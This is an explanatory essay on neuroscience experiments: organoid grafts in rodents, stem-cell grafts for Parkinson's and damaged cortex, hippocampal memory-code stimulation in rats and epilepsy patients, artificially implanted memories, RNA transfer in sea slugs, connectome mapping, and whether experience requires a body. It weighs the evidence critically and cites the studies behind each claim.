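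Anaesthesia reduced activity in the organoid more than in the surrounding cortex, especially at high frequencies. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the graft had connected to neighbouring tissue but still lacked fibres from distant regions that regulate activity across the cortex. A graft can therefore respond to the same flash as the tissue next to it without having the same connections to the rest of the brain.

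### Do grafts change memory?

Revah and colleagues found that the human grafts had no clear effect on the rats' movement or memory. Their memory tests included fear conditioning, in which an animal hears a tone, receives a mild shock and later freezes when it hears the tone again. Rats with grafts froze about as much as other rats.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human cerebral organoids establish subcortical projections in the mouse brain after transplantation*, had found a different result. They injected several very small organoids into each side of the prefrontal cortex of adult mice. Within a month, human fibres had grown more than 4.5 millimetres to reach the hypothalamus. Eight weeks after surgery, 13 mice with grafts froze more in response to the tone than nine mice injected with fluid. The team found the same effect with organoids from a second cell line.

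Shen and Kokaia suggest that the location of the grafts explains the disagreement. The prefrontal cortex helps control fear and memory, while the touch cortex has a less direct role. The studies also used different species, and Revah's rats received their grafts soon after birth, when the brain adapts more easily.

The mice with grafts might have frozen more because they were more frightened by the shock or less able to stop freezing, rather than because they had better memory. General anxiety is a less likely explanation, because they spent as much time as the other mice in the exposed centre of an open box.

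The timing is another problem. Dong and colleagues tested fear at eight weeks, but they first recorded from the human neurons at three months and first showed that those neurons could activate mouse neurons at five months or later. Only 3 of the 10 mouse neurons they tested responded. The connections might have worked earlier, but the study doesn't establish that human neurons caused the extra freezing by joining the mouse's fear circuits. Physical changes around the graft could also have contributed. The paper's claim that transplanted organoids play an important role in higher brain functions is too strong for this evidence.

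### When tissue brings a function with it

In the organoid experiments, the host's wiring largely determined what the graft responded to. Older experiments show that grafted tissue can also transfer a function from the donor. In 1988 Evan Balaban and colleagues reported replacing part of a chick embryo's developing brain with the matching part from a quail. Some of the birds that hatched crowed in a pattern more like a quail's.

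Martin Ralph and colleagues found an even clearer case in hamsters in 1990. A small region of the hypothalamus acts as the animal's daily clock. Normal hamsters have a cycle of about 24 hours, but a mutation can shorten it to about 20. They destroyed the clock in one hamster and implanted clock tissue from a fetus with a different cycle. The hamster's daily rhythm returned, but with the donor's period instead of its own.

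Researchers can also mix two species' cells at the very beginning of development. This produces a chimera, an animal with cells from two different individuals or species. *Crossing species boundaries in regenerative neuroscience with rat–mouse brain chimeras* (Pluchino and Lombardi, 2024) discusses two studies that did this. In one, rat neurons restored smell circuits in mice whose own smell neurons did not work. The rat cells grew inside the mouse's brain, so they could form connections as the brain developed.

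Genes and normal development supplied the function in all three cases, so researchers did not have to record a quail's crow and write it into a chick. The hamsters' new period came from the genes of the clock cells, so any healthy piece of clock tissue from the same kind of donor could have carried it. But a learned skill or a memory of a particular event depends at least partly on synapses that changed during one animal's life. Tissue grown from that animal's stem cells would have the same genes but not those changes.

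Anyone who wanted to graft a skill would therefore have to train the tissue beforehand, as Max Hodak imagines doing with patches of cortex. Shen and Kokaia describe a group that stimulated organoids electrically before grafting them, giving them the same train of 100 pulses every second for four minutes a day. After grafting, these organoids grew more blood vessels and longer fibres than untreated ones. The stimulation helped the tissue develop, but repeating identical pulses could not have taught it to reason or recognise anything. Even if training produced a skill, the graft would need to keep it while growing many times larger and forming thousands of new connections.

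### Grown neurons in people with Parkinson's disease

People with Parkinson's disease have received neurons grown from stem cells. The disease kills neurons that supply dopamine, a signalling chemical, to brain regions that help control movement. Surgeons can inject immature dopamine neurons into one of those regions, the putamen, where the neurons mature and release dopamine.

*From 2D to 3D* describes an early case, reported in 2020, in which a 69-year-old man received cells made from his own tissue. It says his movement improved and he had no adverse reactions over the next two years. A single case can't show that the cells caused the improvement.

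A team at Kyoto University published results from seven patients in 2025. The cells came from a healthy donor, according to the team's later account, *Parkinson's Disease Cell Transplantation Therapy*. Three patients received 2.1 to 2.6 million cells on each side of the brain, and four received 5.3 to 5.5 million. All seven took a drug for 15 months to suppress their immune systems.

The trial mainly tested safety. *A new dawn for Parkinson's disease*, a commentary on it, reports no serious adverse events related to the grafts over two years, and no tumours. Researchers assessed six patients' symptoms while they were off their usual medication, and four moved better than they had before the transplant. But the patients all knew they had received the treatment, and the trial had no comparison group, so expectation could account for some of the improvement.

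A second trial reported in 2025 enrolled 12 people in North America and used cells made from embryonic stem cells. More trials are under way. *Clinical trial highlights* lists one in China planned for 40 patients, and another that uses cells made from each patient's own blood.

These patients are especially relevant because, unlike rats, they can describe what they feel. Someone who can move more easily probably experiences their body differently, and dopamine can also affect mood and motivation. But a dopamine drug can also change how a patient moves and feels, and nobody thinks the drug becomes part of the patient's mind. The grafted neurons might affect experience in the same way, by changing the chemistry around the patient's original neurons.

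### Replacing damaged cortex

A graft that took over the functions of lost cortex would be a much stronger test. The US government's health research agency, ARPA-H, has a programme called Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue, which aims to replace cortex lost to injury or disease with tissue grown from stem cells. Jgamadze and colleagues did something similar in rats by grafting tissue into a hole in the visual cortex. The graft responded to light, but this falls short of restoring sight.

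Experiments with grafts of separate cells have had encouraging results. *Neuronal Replacement in Stem Cell Therapy for Stroke*, a review of research mostly in rodents, reports that cortical neurons grafted into damaged visual cortex formed connections like those of the area's original neurons, and that some of the grafted neurons responded to particular visual stimuli.

Making the right connections over long distances is harder. Xing, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair*, list random wiring, immature tissue and poor blood supply among the current problems. They propose combining the graft with electrodes so that a computer could monitor the organoid and the surrounding brain, then stimulate one or both to strengthen useful connections. Researchers could also test each organoid's activity in the dish and implant only those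 that meet a set standard.

The team, which includes Brainoware's builders Hongwei Cai and Feng Guo, proposes using the closed loop from those experiments in a living brain. The researchers describe the technology as being at an early stage. New tissue also wouldn't recover whatever the damaged cortex had stored. A person might use it to learn to recognise faces again, but it would not contain any memory of their mother's face.

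If a patient lost part of their visual field after a stroke, received a graft and then reported seeing there again, the graft would probably be helping to produce human visual experience. Researchers could test this by temporarily silencing the graft. If sight in that area disappeared and then returned when the graft became active again, the connection would be hard to deny. This wouldn't test Chalmers's argument, however, because nobody would have matched each new neuron to an old one.

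### Whose experience could a graft join?

A graft can affect a host's experience without having any of its own. Electrodes made a blind patient see simple forms, but nobody concludes that the electrodes were conscious. Sight depends on the eyes, yet few people think an eye can see by itself. A graft might likewise supply signals that other parts of the brain turn into experience.

The graft might also become part of the system that has the experience, as a person's own cortex presumably is. Under global workspace theory, its signals would then have to be available to many other processes. The rats that learned to lick in response to blue light used a signal from the graft to guide their behavior, which is a small step in that direction. But a simple habit may not need a workspace, so the result doesn't show that the signal was conscious.

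The boundary between graft and host matters more under integrated information theory, because a graft could join the host's conscious whole only if the two were sufficiently unified. Otherwise, the graft might form a separate whole, and there could be two subjects in one skull. Wilson and colleagues found fewer mouse synapses in the centre of a graft than at its edge, although they counted them in only one mouse. In Revah and colleagues' rats, each burst involved about 73% of the neurons they recorded in the graft, and the neurons fired together more closely than neurons in ordinary rat cortex. Both findings suggest that a graft may be more tightly connected to itself than to its host. Neither study measured integrated information, the quantity the theory uses, and nobody knows how to calculate it for a whole brain.

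We can't tell from the rat's behaviour which of these possibilities is right. If the graft had a separate experience, it would have no obvious way to express that experience through the rat. If the graft joined the rat's experience, the rat might still behave much as it did before, like Revah and colleagues' animals.

Even if a graft clearly contributed to its host's experience, it might have no experience outside the host. Revah and colleagues compared their grafted neurons with neurons in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from two people with epilepsy, aged 3 and 18. Before surgery, that tissue may well have contributed to what the patients felt. Its neurons could still fire in the laboratory and were more developed than those in the grafts, but few people would think that a slice of it was having experiences of its own.

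## Moving neural codes and memories into another nervous system

Grafted tissue can carry a function that its genes specify, such as a hamster's daily rhythm, but nobody has used a graft to pass on something the donor learned. Another approach moves only information. An experimenter records the activity that accompanies a memory in one brain, then uses electrodes to produce similar activity in another. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues (2013) tried this with pairs of rats.

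### From a trained rat to an untrained one

In the task, a lever appeared on the left or right of one wall and the rat pressed it. The rat then had to poke its nose into a sensor on the opposite wall until a delay ended. Both levers then appeared, and the rat earned a little water by pressing the one it had not pressed. It therefore had to remember its first press, and it made more mistakes after longer delays.

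Forming this kind of memory depends on the hippocampus, where signals pass from an area called CA3 to one called CA1. The researchers implanted 16 fine wires in the hippocampus on each side of the brain, eight in CA3 and eight in CA1. They then fitted a model that used the spikes in CA3 to predict the firing in CA1. For a single CA3 input, a simple model of this type has the form:

u(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(τ) x(t − τ) + ΣΣ k₂(τ₁, τ₂) x(t − τ₁) x(t − τ₂)

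Here x is 1 when the CA3 neuron fires and 0 when it doesn't, and u is the predicted drive on the CA1 neuron. The constant k₀ is the drive without any input, k₁ gives the effect of a spike that occurred τ milliseconds ago, and k₂ gives the extra effect of two spikes together. For example, if either of two spikes alone would add 2 units of drive but the pair adds 7, the k₁ terms supply 4 units and the k₂ terms supply the other 3. The full model used eight CA3 sites to predict firing at eight CA1 sites.

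The CA1 patterns the model predicted when a trained rat pressed the first lever differed between trials the rat went on to get right and those it got wrong. Deadwyler and colleagues call the patterns from successful trials "strong codes". Stimulating a trained rat's CA1 with strong codes as it pressed the lever improved its later choices, but delivering the same pulses three seconds late did not.

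The team then used a trained rat as a donor for an untrained recipient. The recipient already knew how to press the levers and to choose the opposite one, but it had never faced a delay longer than the one to three seconds it needed to cross the box and poke its nose. Both rats did the task at the same time in separate boxes, and the same lever appeared first in each.

When the donor's CA3 activity predicted a strong code, software could turn the predicted CA1 pattern into small electrical pulses. The software sent these pulses to the matching electrodes in the recipient's CA1 as the recipient pressed its own lever. The recipient then had to wait 8, 12 or 16 seconds before choosing.

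Five recipients were paired with six donors over 23 sessions and received stimulation on half of these longer trials. All five chose correctly more often with stimulation than without it. Even with stimulation, they did worse than fully trained rats, and their accuracy fell as the delay grew. Pulses from two different donors helped the same recipient about equally.

The evidence is weaker than the reported statistics suggest. Deadwyler and colleagues analyzed the data as hundreds of independent observations, although only five rats received the donors' patterns. Their test statistic also corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002, not below 0.001 as they report.

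The researchers list three controls, none of which significantly improved performance: scrambling the model's coefficients, sending the pulses three seconds late, and using patterns from the recipient's own hippocampus instead of the donor's. The last is the most interesting because it suggests that the trained donor supplied something the untrained recipient's own activity lacked. But they don't show data for this control, and the graphs they cite for the other two come from trained rats.

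### How much information was sent?

The rat only had to remember "left" or "right", so even a perfect transfer would have delivered one bit per trial, the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely options. At that rate, spelling a seven-letter word would take about 33 trials, because picking one of 26 letters takes about 4.7 bits.

The recipient didn't need that bit, because it had just seen and pressed the same lever itself. It had also learned the rule beforehand. The pulses may have helped it retain something it already knew, which would be useful but a much smaller effect than giving it a new memory.

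A better test would be to send the "left" pattern to a recipient rat that had just pressed the right lever. If the pattern carried the memory, the rat should behave as if it had pressed the left lever, so it would press the right lever again and miss its reward. Deadwyler and colleagues do not list this test among their controls.

Earlier in 2013, Miguel Pais-Vieira, Miguel Nicolelis and colleagues had linked the brains of two rats by sending signals from one rat's sensorimotor cortex to the other's while the second rat was choosing what to do. Deadwyler and colleagues point out that their own pulses arrived up to 16 seconds before the choice, so they could not simply have triggered a movement.

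That is a fair distinction, but the earlier experiment was stronger in another respect, because its recipient needed the signal from the other rat's brain to know which option to choose. The recipient had also learned what to do when it felt the stimulation, much as Revah and colleagues' rats learned to lick when blue light activated their grafts. An animal can learn to use an unfamiliar signal without receiving the sender's memory or experience.

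### Giving patients their own codes back

The same research groups later tried their model in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted in their brains to find the source of their seizures. Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) report in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* that stimulation improved short-term memory by 37% and longer-term retention of pictures by 35%.

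Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) describes the two tests, which involved eight patients. In one, patients saw a simple image, such as a block of colour, waited briefly, then picked it out from four or five images. In the other, they had to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier. The improvements are relative to each baseline, so a patient who normally recognised 40 photographs out of 100 would recognise 54 after a 35% improvement, not 75.

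In this study, the researchers recorded each patient's hippocampus, modelled the activity that accompanied correct answers, and used the model to stimulate the same patient, so nobody received another person's code. Hampson described this as a way to "tap into a patient's own memory content", but the researchers designed the model to reinforce the patient's usual activity during successful learning, regardless of what the pictures showed.

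Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, warn that researchers have over-generalised from small clinical studies such as this one. They note that nobody has yet established whether the effect extends to larger groups, other tasks or other brain regions. They also report that directly stimulating the human hippocampus has often made memory worse, so the pattern and timing of the pulses probably matter.

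### Codes for animals, buildings and tools

In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tried to write something more specific. They recorded from 14 patients with epilepsy as the patients looked at pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. They looked for activity that accompanied each category and removed whatever it shared with the others. This gave each patient a separate four-second stimulation pattern for each category.

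The patients then saw new pictures. On some trials they received the code for the picture's category, on others a code for a different category, and on the rest no stimulation. Between 15 and 75 minutes later, they rated how familiar these pictures and others they had not seen looked. The researchers compared stimulated and unstimulated trials for 67 combinations of patient and category. The table gives the number of combinations in which memory changed significantly.

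| Code the patient received | Better | Worse | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same category as the picture | 9 | 5 | 53 |
| Different category | 7 | 9 | 51 |

Roeder and colleagues report significant changes in 22.4% of combinations. This fits the table only if we count both rows (30 of 134). The matching codes alone give 14 of 67, or 20.9%. They also report that improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one, which is true for the matching codes, but the two rows together had 16 improvements and 14 declines.

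If the codes carried category information, matching codes should have helped much more than mismatched ones. The difference between nine improvements and seven is small and could easily be due to chance. Roeder and colleagues acknowledge that the codes were less specific than they intended. They suggest that pictures from different categories may have shared features such as colour, and that two people may attend to different parts of the same picture.

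Individual results are also unreliable. A typical combination had six or seven trials with a matching code and about 11 without stimulation. With so few trials, the tests had a statistical power of about 10%, meaning they would have detected a real effect of the expected size only about one time in ten. Low power also makes the significant results more likely to exaggerate an effect.

All nine improvements with matching codes came from five of the six patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Such patients might be the ones who could benefit, but two patients accounted for six of the nine improvements. With all categories taken together, three patients improved significantly with matching codes and four got worse. Random pulses made memory worse in the five patients who received them.

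These patients could at least report whether a picture felt familiar, so the earlier stimulation may have changed how some of them consciously experienced remembering. But they had all seen the pictures themselves, and the stimulation did not make anyone remember a picture they had never seen.

The clinical goal may also require more than reinforcing healthy activity. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* notes that stimulation relying on a brain network may stop working once disease damages that network too badly. A true prosthesis would then have to replace the hippocampus's output instead of helping the hippocampus produce it. *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls current approaches to memory prostheses largely exploratory.

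### Memories made without the usual experience

Experimenters can also create a memory without copying it from another animal. Young zebra finches normally listen to an adult's song, remember it and practise until their own song resembles it. In 2019 Wenchan Zhao, Todd Roberts and colleagues used light to activate a pathway in young finches' brains that helps them learn an adult's song.

The length of each flash determined how long the neurons fired. Scientific American reports that the birds treated the duration of firing as the length of a note and began to practise notes they had never heard. They sang the resulting songs in appropriate social situations, although the songs were not very good. Roberts told UT Southwestern that the team had implanted the memories and used them to guide the birds' learning.

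The researchers wrote only the timing, not a melody, into birds that already had the muscles, brain circuits and inclination to sing. Damaging the pathway after a bird had learned from an adult did not stop the bird from copying the song, so the timing information must be stored somewhere beyond the pathway, according to TheScienceBreaker. An engineer may therefore be able to write a memory through an accessible pathway without knowing exactly where or how the brain will store it.

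In *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019) created a memory linking a smell with something good or bad. They used mice in which light could activate M72, a small structure in the brain's smell system that collects signals from one type of smell receptor. The odour acetophenone activates M72 and several similar structures. Another odour, carvone, activates some of the others but not M72.

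In an early version of the experiment, mice received ten electric shocks, each during the last second of a ten-second train of flashes to M72. The researchers then replaced the shocks with light as well, activating either of two pathways into a brain region involved in motivation, one associated with aversion and the other with reward. Afterwards they put the mice in a box with acetophenone at one end and carvone at the other.

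Mice trained with the aversive pathway (12 mice) avoided acetophenone, and those trained with the reward pathway (10 mice) preferred it, although neither group had smelled it before. Mice that received the same two kinds of stimulation at separate times did not learn the association, so the stimulation alone wasn't responsible. Mice needed the same part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, to act on either the artificial memory or an ordinary smell memory.

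Vetere and colleagues also compared activity in 18 brain regions when mice recalled a real or an artificial memory. The patterns were similar, with a correlation of 0.77. But the correlation was 0.80 between mice exposed only to the real odour and mice exposed only to the flashes, with no shock or aversive stimulation in either group. The similarity therefore probably reflects how the brain responds to these smells more than it reflects the memory itself.

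"Absence of experience" in the paper's title means that the mice had not been exposed to the odour or received a real reward or punishment. The flashes may well still have caused a sensation of smell, and activating the aversive pathway may have been unpleasant. The researchers induced learning artificially in animals that were already capable of experience.

Other laboratories have obtained similar results. *Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food* describes mice that received flashes of light to a related structure, M71, while eating. They later preferred acetophenone, but mice without the light-sensitive protein did not. *Maggot Instructor* reports that activating one type of smell neuron together with reward neurons made fly larvae prefer a matching odour.

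Researchers can create these memories in different mice because M72 collects signals from the same kind of receptor in every mouse. They therefore know which structure to activate without first recording that mouse's memories. A memory of a particular wedding has no such standard location, because which cells store it depends partly on which cells were active in that person's brain at the time.

Researchers can work around this by labelling cells that are active while a mouse explores one place, then reactivating them while it receives a shock somewhere else. The mouse may then fear the first place. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* contrasts a precise version of this method with an earlier experiment that activated labelled cells across much of the brain for minutes or hours. In that experiment, neither place alone frightened the mice. They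 recalled the memory only when the researchers reactivated the cells from the first place while the mice were in the second. Activating the right cells may therefore not be enough if the timing is wrong or too many other cells are also active.

### RNA from trained sea slugs

All of these experiments rest on the assumption that electrical activity is the right thing to copy or produce. In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization*, Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018) instead tested whether transferring RNA from a trained sea slug could make an untrained one behave as though it had been trained. RNA is a molecule that cells copy from their DNA, and some RNA helps control which genes are active.

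The researchers gave the donor slugs electric shocks to the tail on two days. A slug pulls in its siphon, a small tube for expelling water, when touched. Trained slugs later kept the siphon withdrawn for an average of 56 seconds after a light touch, compared with about one second in untrained slugs. This general increase in responsiveness is called sensitisation.

For each injection, the team extracted RNA from the nervous systems of four or five slugs. A day later, the seven slugs given RNA from shocked donors withdrew their siphons for an average of 38 seconds, compared with about five seconds for the seven given RNA from untrained donors. The person who tested the slugs didn't know which treatment each had received.

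The effect seemed to require the recipient's DNA to be methylated, meaning tagged with small chemical groups that can alter gene activity. Slugs that also received a drug that blocks methylation withdrew their siphons for only 1.4 seconds. The comparison group still averaged about 36 seconds, but it had only three slugs.

The team also added RNA to neurons in a dish. Sensory neurons treated with RNA from trained slugs fired 57% more spikes when the researchers applied a current, while those treated with RNA from untrained slugs fired 36% fewer. Motor neurons did not become more excitable. Connections between sensory and motor neurons did not change significantly on average, although 5 of 32 became much stronger. Bédécarrats and colleagues admit that these changes were modest compared with the change in behaviour.

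They conclude that RNA can transfer the essential parts of this memory and that at least some memories may be stored outside synapses. But the donors had received painful shocks, so their RNA might instead carry a general signal of injury or stress that makes other slugs more reactive. Comparing the effects with those of RNA from unshocked slugs would not rule this out. The RNA might also change the recipient's neurons without containing a record of what happened, as a hormone can change behaviour without carrying a memory.

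These explanations are hard to separate because the memory being tested, sensitisation, is little more than increased reactivity after something unpleasant. In a stronger test, two groups of donors would receive the same number of shocks, but one group would be touched on the left before each shock and the other on the right. If recipients reacted more strongly to touch on the side their donors had learned to associate with shock, a general stress signal could not explain the difference.

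Similar claims have a poor record. In the 1960s, scientists reported that flatworms acquired the training of other flatworms by eating them, and that untrained rats changed their behaviour after receiving RNA from trained ones. Many attempts to reproduce these effects failed. Critics blamed poorly defined methods and inadequate controls for stress and arousal. Bédécarrats and colleagues acknowledge this history and argue that their work is stronger because biologists understand sensitisation in the sea slug unusually well. That is an advantage, but this history makes independent replication more important than usual.

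David Glanzman, who led the slug study, also co-wrote the 2019 review by Abraham and colleagues. The review finds little evidence that mechanisms outside synapses are enough on their own for long-term memory, especially in mammals. Even if RNA carries sensitisation in slugs, it may not carry a person's memory of a conversation.

### Why one brain's code may mean nothing in another

Suppose a donor has three neurons and represents "left" by firing the first and third, while a recipient represents it by firing the second and third. Copying the donor's pattern would produce the wrong pattern in the recipient. The experimenter needs to translate between the two codes, and must learn the translation from events that both brains have encountered.

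In the simplest case, the recipient's pattern r is the donor's pattern d multiplied by a table of numbers T, so r = Td. With 16 recording sites in each brain, T has 16 × 16 = 256 entries, and the experimenter needs at least 16 suitably different shared events to calculate them. With a million neurons in each brain, T has a trillion entries, and the minimum rises to a million events. Regularities in the codes could reduce these numbers, but the real relationship is unlikely to be this simple.

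Human codes differ from person to person. Roeder and colleagues had to derive separate patterns for each patient, even for the same category of picture. Deadwyler and colleagues avoided much of this problem because their rats all did the same simple task and had electrodes at matching sites. Different donors gave similar results, which may mean that the rats shared a code or that the stimulation had a fairly general effect on memory.

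A code can also change within one brain. Laura Driscoll and colleagues reported in 2017 that as mice repeated the same task over several weeks, different neurons became active, although the mice continued to perform well. This is called representational drift. The brain can adjust gradually as the pattern changes, but a recording from last month may no longer match the current pattern. Electrodes can also shift and begin to detect different neurons, so Mo and colleagues list compensating for drift as a requirement for a long-lasting memory prosthesis.

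Electrodes also can't set the strength of each synapse individually. Roeder and colleagues could stimulate through no more than 16 channels per patient, while a single CA1 neuron can have tens of thousands of synapses. Each pulse may change many connections at once.

To show that synapses are enough to store a memory, researchers would ideally take an animal that had never had an experience, make the synaptic changes that the experience would produce, and see whether the animal acquired the memory. Abraham and colleagues call this test mimicry and found very little evidence that anyone could do it. In the closest attempt they found, researchers weakened and then restored certain connections in animals that already had a fear memory. The fear disappeared and came back, but the experiment did not create it in an animal that had never learned it.

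### Reading a whole brain is easier than writing one

Researchers can map connections between neurons on a much larger scale than they can change them. A complete map of the connections in a nervous system is called a connectome. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with nearly 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which contains roughly half a billion synapses.

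Philip Shiu and colleagues built a computer simulation from the fly map. Each simulated neuron adds up signals from the neurons connected to it and fires when the total passes a threshold. When they activated simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted neurons that help a real fly begin to feed. Researchers can therefore learn a lot from a wiring diagram about how a brain produces a simple behaviour.

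But the simulation is not a complete copy of a particular fly's mind. The model estimates each connection's strength mainly from its number of synapses, gives all neurons the same simple electrical properties, and leaves out much of the brain's chemistry. Making the map also requires killing the animal and imaging extremely thin slices of its brain. The resulting map shows the brain's structure at one moment but doesn't include its activity.

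To write that structure into living tissue, a device that set the strength of one synapse every second would need about a year and a half for the fly's 50 million synapses. For a human brain, which has perhaps 100 trillion, it would need about three million years. No such device exists, and the tissue would keep changing earlier connections while the device worked on later ones.

Light gives experimenters more precise control over neurons than electrodes do. In mice, researchers can use it to activate dozens of individually targeted neurons in a chosen pattern. This controls the neurons' activity but doesn't set the connections that make a memory last. It also usually requires genetically changing the neurons and delivering light into the brain.

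### Putting an artificial network into living tissue

Nobody appears to have copied the weights of a trained artificial neural network into living tissue. A weight is a number that determines how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. Software can copy these numbers exactly between computers, but a living neuron has no place to enter them.

A network with one input, eight hidden units and three outputs has 32 weights, eight from the input to the hidden units and 24 from the hidden units to the outputs. The networks in the grid-world experiment with cultured neurons were about this size. To copy all 32 weights, an engineer would need to assign each unit to a neuron or group of neurons, create the right connections and prevent unwanted ones. Each connection would also need to have the correct strength and keep it while the tissue was active.

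Artificial units do not match neurons closely. An artificial unit can increase the activity of one target and decrease that of another, while most neurons either excite or inhibit all their targets, so the engineer might need to replace one unit with two groups of neurons. Artificial units also usually pass on numbers, which the engineer would have to translate into firing rates or spike times. Current language models have many billions of weights, so success with 32 would be a very small start.

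Training the tissue to behave like the network would be more realistic. The engineer could give both systems the same inputs and stimulate the tissue until its outputs matched the network's. The closed-loop experiments on cultured neurons offer a starting point, but the trained tissue would be a new network with its own connections, not a copy of the original. A functionalist would also want to know whether the two systems had the same internal organisation.

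## Does experience need a body? Evidence from patients and body illusions

Neural tissue on a chip has no heart, gut or skin, and training it to behave like an artificial network would not give it any. Some people think it therefore can't have experiences. The claim that experience needs a body can mean at least three things. A brain might have to develop in a body before it can have any experience. A developed brain might stop having experiences if it lost its body. Or experience might be possible without a body but lack much of what human experience contains, such as hunger, balance and the feeling of having hands.

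Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. If a body matters only during development, a brain removed from an adult could still have experiences, but an organoid kept in a dish for five years could not. Attaching the organoid to a robot after that might be too late. If a body matters only for human-like content, the organoid could have experiences, though perhaps none we would recognise.

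### Growing up in a body

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment with pairs of kittens that had spent most of their lives in the dark. During sessions in the light, one kitten walked around in a harness connected by a bar to a small basket that carried the other. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten learned to guide its movements by sight. Moving a body therefore shapes how a brain uses vision, though the experiment isn't evidence that the carried kitten saw nothing.

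People may be able to feel body parts they have never had. In 2000, Peter Brugger and colleagues described a woman born without forearms or legs who had felt phantom limbs for as long as she could remember. Her brain may have had an inherited plan for a body with four limbs, or she may have built the sensations from watching other people. She still had a head, a trunk and internal organs, so her case does not show that experience can occur without a body.

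Nobody has studied a person who developed without a body, so the claim about development is untested in the form relevant to organoids. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) notes that an organoid has never interacted with the outside world, which counts against experience if a brain needs a history of such interaction. In favour of experience, it notes that an organoid has developed as an intact whole, without the violent disruption that a removed or surgically divided brain suffers.

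### Feeling that a body is yours

Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen reported the rubber-hand illusion in 1998. A participant looks at a rubber hand while a screen hides their real one, and an experimenter brushes both hands at the same time. Many participants soon report that the touch seems to come from the rubber hand and that the hand feels like their own. The effect is weaker in the usual control condition, where the experimenter brushes the hands out of sync. According to *Demand characteristics challenge effects in embodiment and presence*, the illusion also requires the rubber hand to have a suitable shape and orientation.

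The usual explanation is that the brain combines what a person sees with what they feel, and gives more weight to the more reliable signal. If vision places the hand at v and the sense of position places it at p, the best combined estimate is:

(v/σᵥ² + p/σₚ²) / (1/σᵥ² + 1/σₚ²)

Each σ² is the variance of a signal, so a larger value means a less reliable signal. Suppose the rubber hand is 15 centimetres from the real one, and the sense of position has four times the variance of vision. The estimated position of the hand is then 12 centimetres from the real hand, towards the rubber one. In experiments, people usually misjudge their hand's position by only a few centimetres, perhaps because the brain only partly treats the two signals as coming from one hand. Brushing the hands out of time gives the brain further evidence that the signals come from different hands.

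Full-body illusions extend the method. In a 2007 experiment by Bigna Lenggenhager, Olaf Blanke and colleagues, participants wore a headset that showed their own back, filmed from two metres behind. An experimenter stroked the participant's back, and the headset showed the strokes either immediately or after a delay. Without the delay, participants identified more strongly with the body they saw in front of them. When they later tried to walk back to where they had been standing, with their eyes covered, they stopped too close to where that body had appeared.

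Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from suggestion. *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia* reports that people who respond readily to hypnotic suggestion also tend to report stronger rubber-hand effects. Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022) dispute that interpretation of the data in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*. Slater and Ehrsson (2022) discuss the same experiment, which had 353 participants, and argue that combining the senses matters more than suggestion in *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*.

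In their 2022 reply, Lush and Seth maintain that participants produce at least part of the effect themselves, in response to cues about what the experimenter expects. The control condition may not remove this problem. *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures* argues that participants' beliefs about the experiment's purpose can affect the comparison between brushing in time and out of time.

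The dispute matters less for the question of embodiment than for the science of touch. If suggestion makes someone feel that a rubber hand is theirs, the brain has still produced a feeling of ownership for something outside the body. That conclusion would be undermined only if participants were merely saying what the experimenter wanted. But all the participants had real bodies that kept sending signals throughout, so the illusions show that a brain can assign ownership to the wrong body without showing that it can have experience with no body at all. They also make it plausible that a person could come to feel that a robot's hand was theirs, but that person would already have a lifetime's experience of having hands.

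### Signals from the heart

The brain also has to interpret signals from inside the body, which is called interoception. Seth proposes that this works by prediction, as he does for sight. Suppose someone's brain expects a heart rate of 70 beats a minute and receives a signal suggesting 100. If both are equally reliable, the formula above gives an estimate of 85. The brain can then revise its expectation or act on the body to slow the heart. It also has to infer why the heart is beating fast. It attributes a racing heart to exertion after climbing stairs, while the same heart rate before an exam may contribute to a feeling of fear.

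The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio gives feelings an even more basic role. Damasio and Carvalho (2013) argue that feelings arise from the regulation of the body's internal state and let an animal sense whether its condition is good or bad for it. Hunger, for example, helps the animal learn what caused a shortage and how to correct it. In *Consciousness begins with feeling, not thinking*, Damasio and Damasio also claim that consciousness is impossible without such feelings. Their theory explains well what feelings are for but, like Seth's, does not explain why we feel only some of the body's regulation.

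Experiments have tried to connect these ideas to the heartbeat. When researchers align recordings of the brain's electrical activity with each heartbeat and average them, they find a small response to the heart. *Brain State Relays Self-Processing and Heartbeat-Evoked Cortical Responses* describes a full-body illusion in which this response varied with how strongly people identified with the body they saw, 250 to 305 milliseconds after the beat. Babo-Rebelo, Wolpert and colleagues (2016), in *Is the cardiac monitoring function related to the self*, linked heartbeat responses to whether people's thoughts involved themselves, and confirmed part of the result with electrodes inside two patients' brains.

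The heartbeat can also affect what people notice. *The Mind From Within* describes an experiment in which researchers could predict whether a person would see a faint pattern from the brain's response to the heartbeat just before it appeared. But the effect isn't always in the same direction. In *Heart–brain interactions shape somatosensory perception and evoked potentials*, people were less likely to detect a touch that followed a larger brain response to the heartbeat. They seemed to need stronger evidence before answering "yes", so part of the effect may be in how they answered rather than what they felt.

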